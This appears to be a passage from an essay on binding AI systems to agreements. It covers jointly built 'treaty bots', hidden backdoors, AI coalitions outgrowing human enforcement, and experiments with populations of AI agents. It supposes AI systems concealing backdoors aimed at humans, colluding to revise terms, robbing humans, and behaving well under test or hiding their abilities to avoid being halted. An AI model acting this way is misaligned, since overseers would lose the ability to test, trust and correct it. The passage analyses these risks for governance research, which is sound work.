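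A commitment device must also bind a party that may later outthink its enforcer. One candidate is a treaty bot, an AI system that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. Guive Assadi warns that one party might hide a back door in it, or that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it. A, B and C would have good reason to search for back doors that could be used against them, but no such reason to report one that worked only against humans, who would be the party least able to find it.

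Rivalry could make early promises more durable, since B and C might still be able to punish A for breaking them after humans had lost that ability. But all three would be growing stronger than humans at the same time, so they would all be tempted to revise the terms.

Hall also thinks limits must be in place before the capability arrives. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he concedes that companies have weak incentives to give up power. The possible pressures he names are the threat of government action, an advantage over competitors and public demand, but he judges that none is strong enough alone at present. A company could instead promise that, once its main competitors had done the same, it would accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work. This would ease the fear of falling behind. But the agreement would be among companies, which human institutions can still influence,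 and it would have to carry over to AI systems that might not regard it as their own.

Acting early also means choosing terms before anyone has seen how AI coalitions behave. People who write constitutions for humans have known much more about how those they govern behave, and most new constitutions still fail. Weingast cites research finding that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years.

Experiments could reduce some of this ignorance. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running matched populations of AI agents under different institutions and comparing the results. Researchers could have two populations trade in markets that differ in whether the register marks human owners, then count how often the agents in each market rob humans. They could also let the agents agree on a joint division, since such agreements defeat many of these designs. But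 the agents might behave better in a test than they would with real power, just as a capable system might hide its abilities to avoid being halted.
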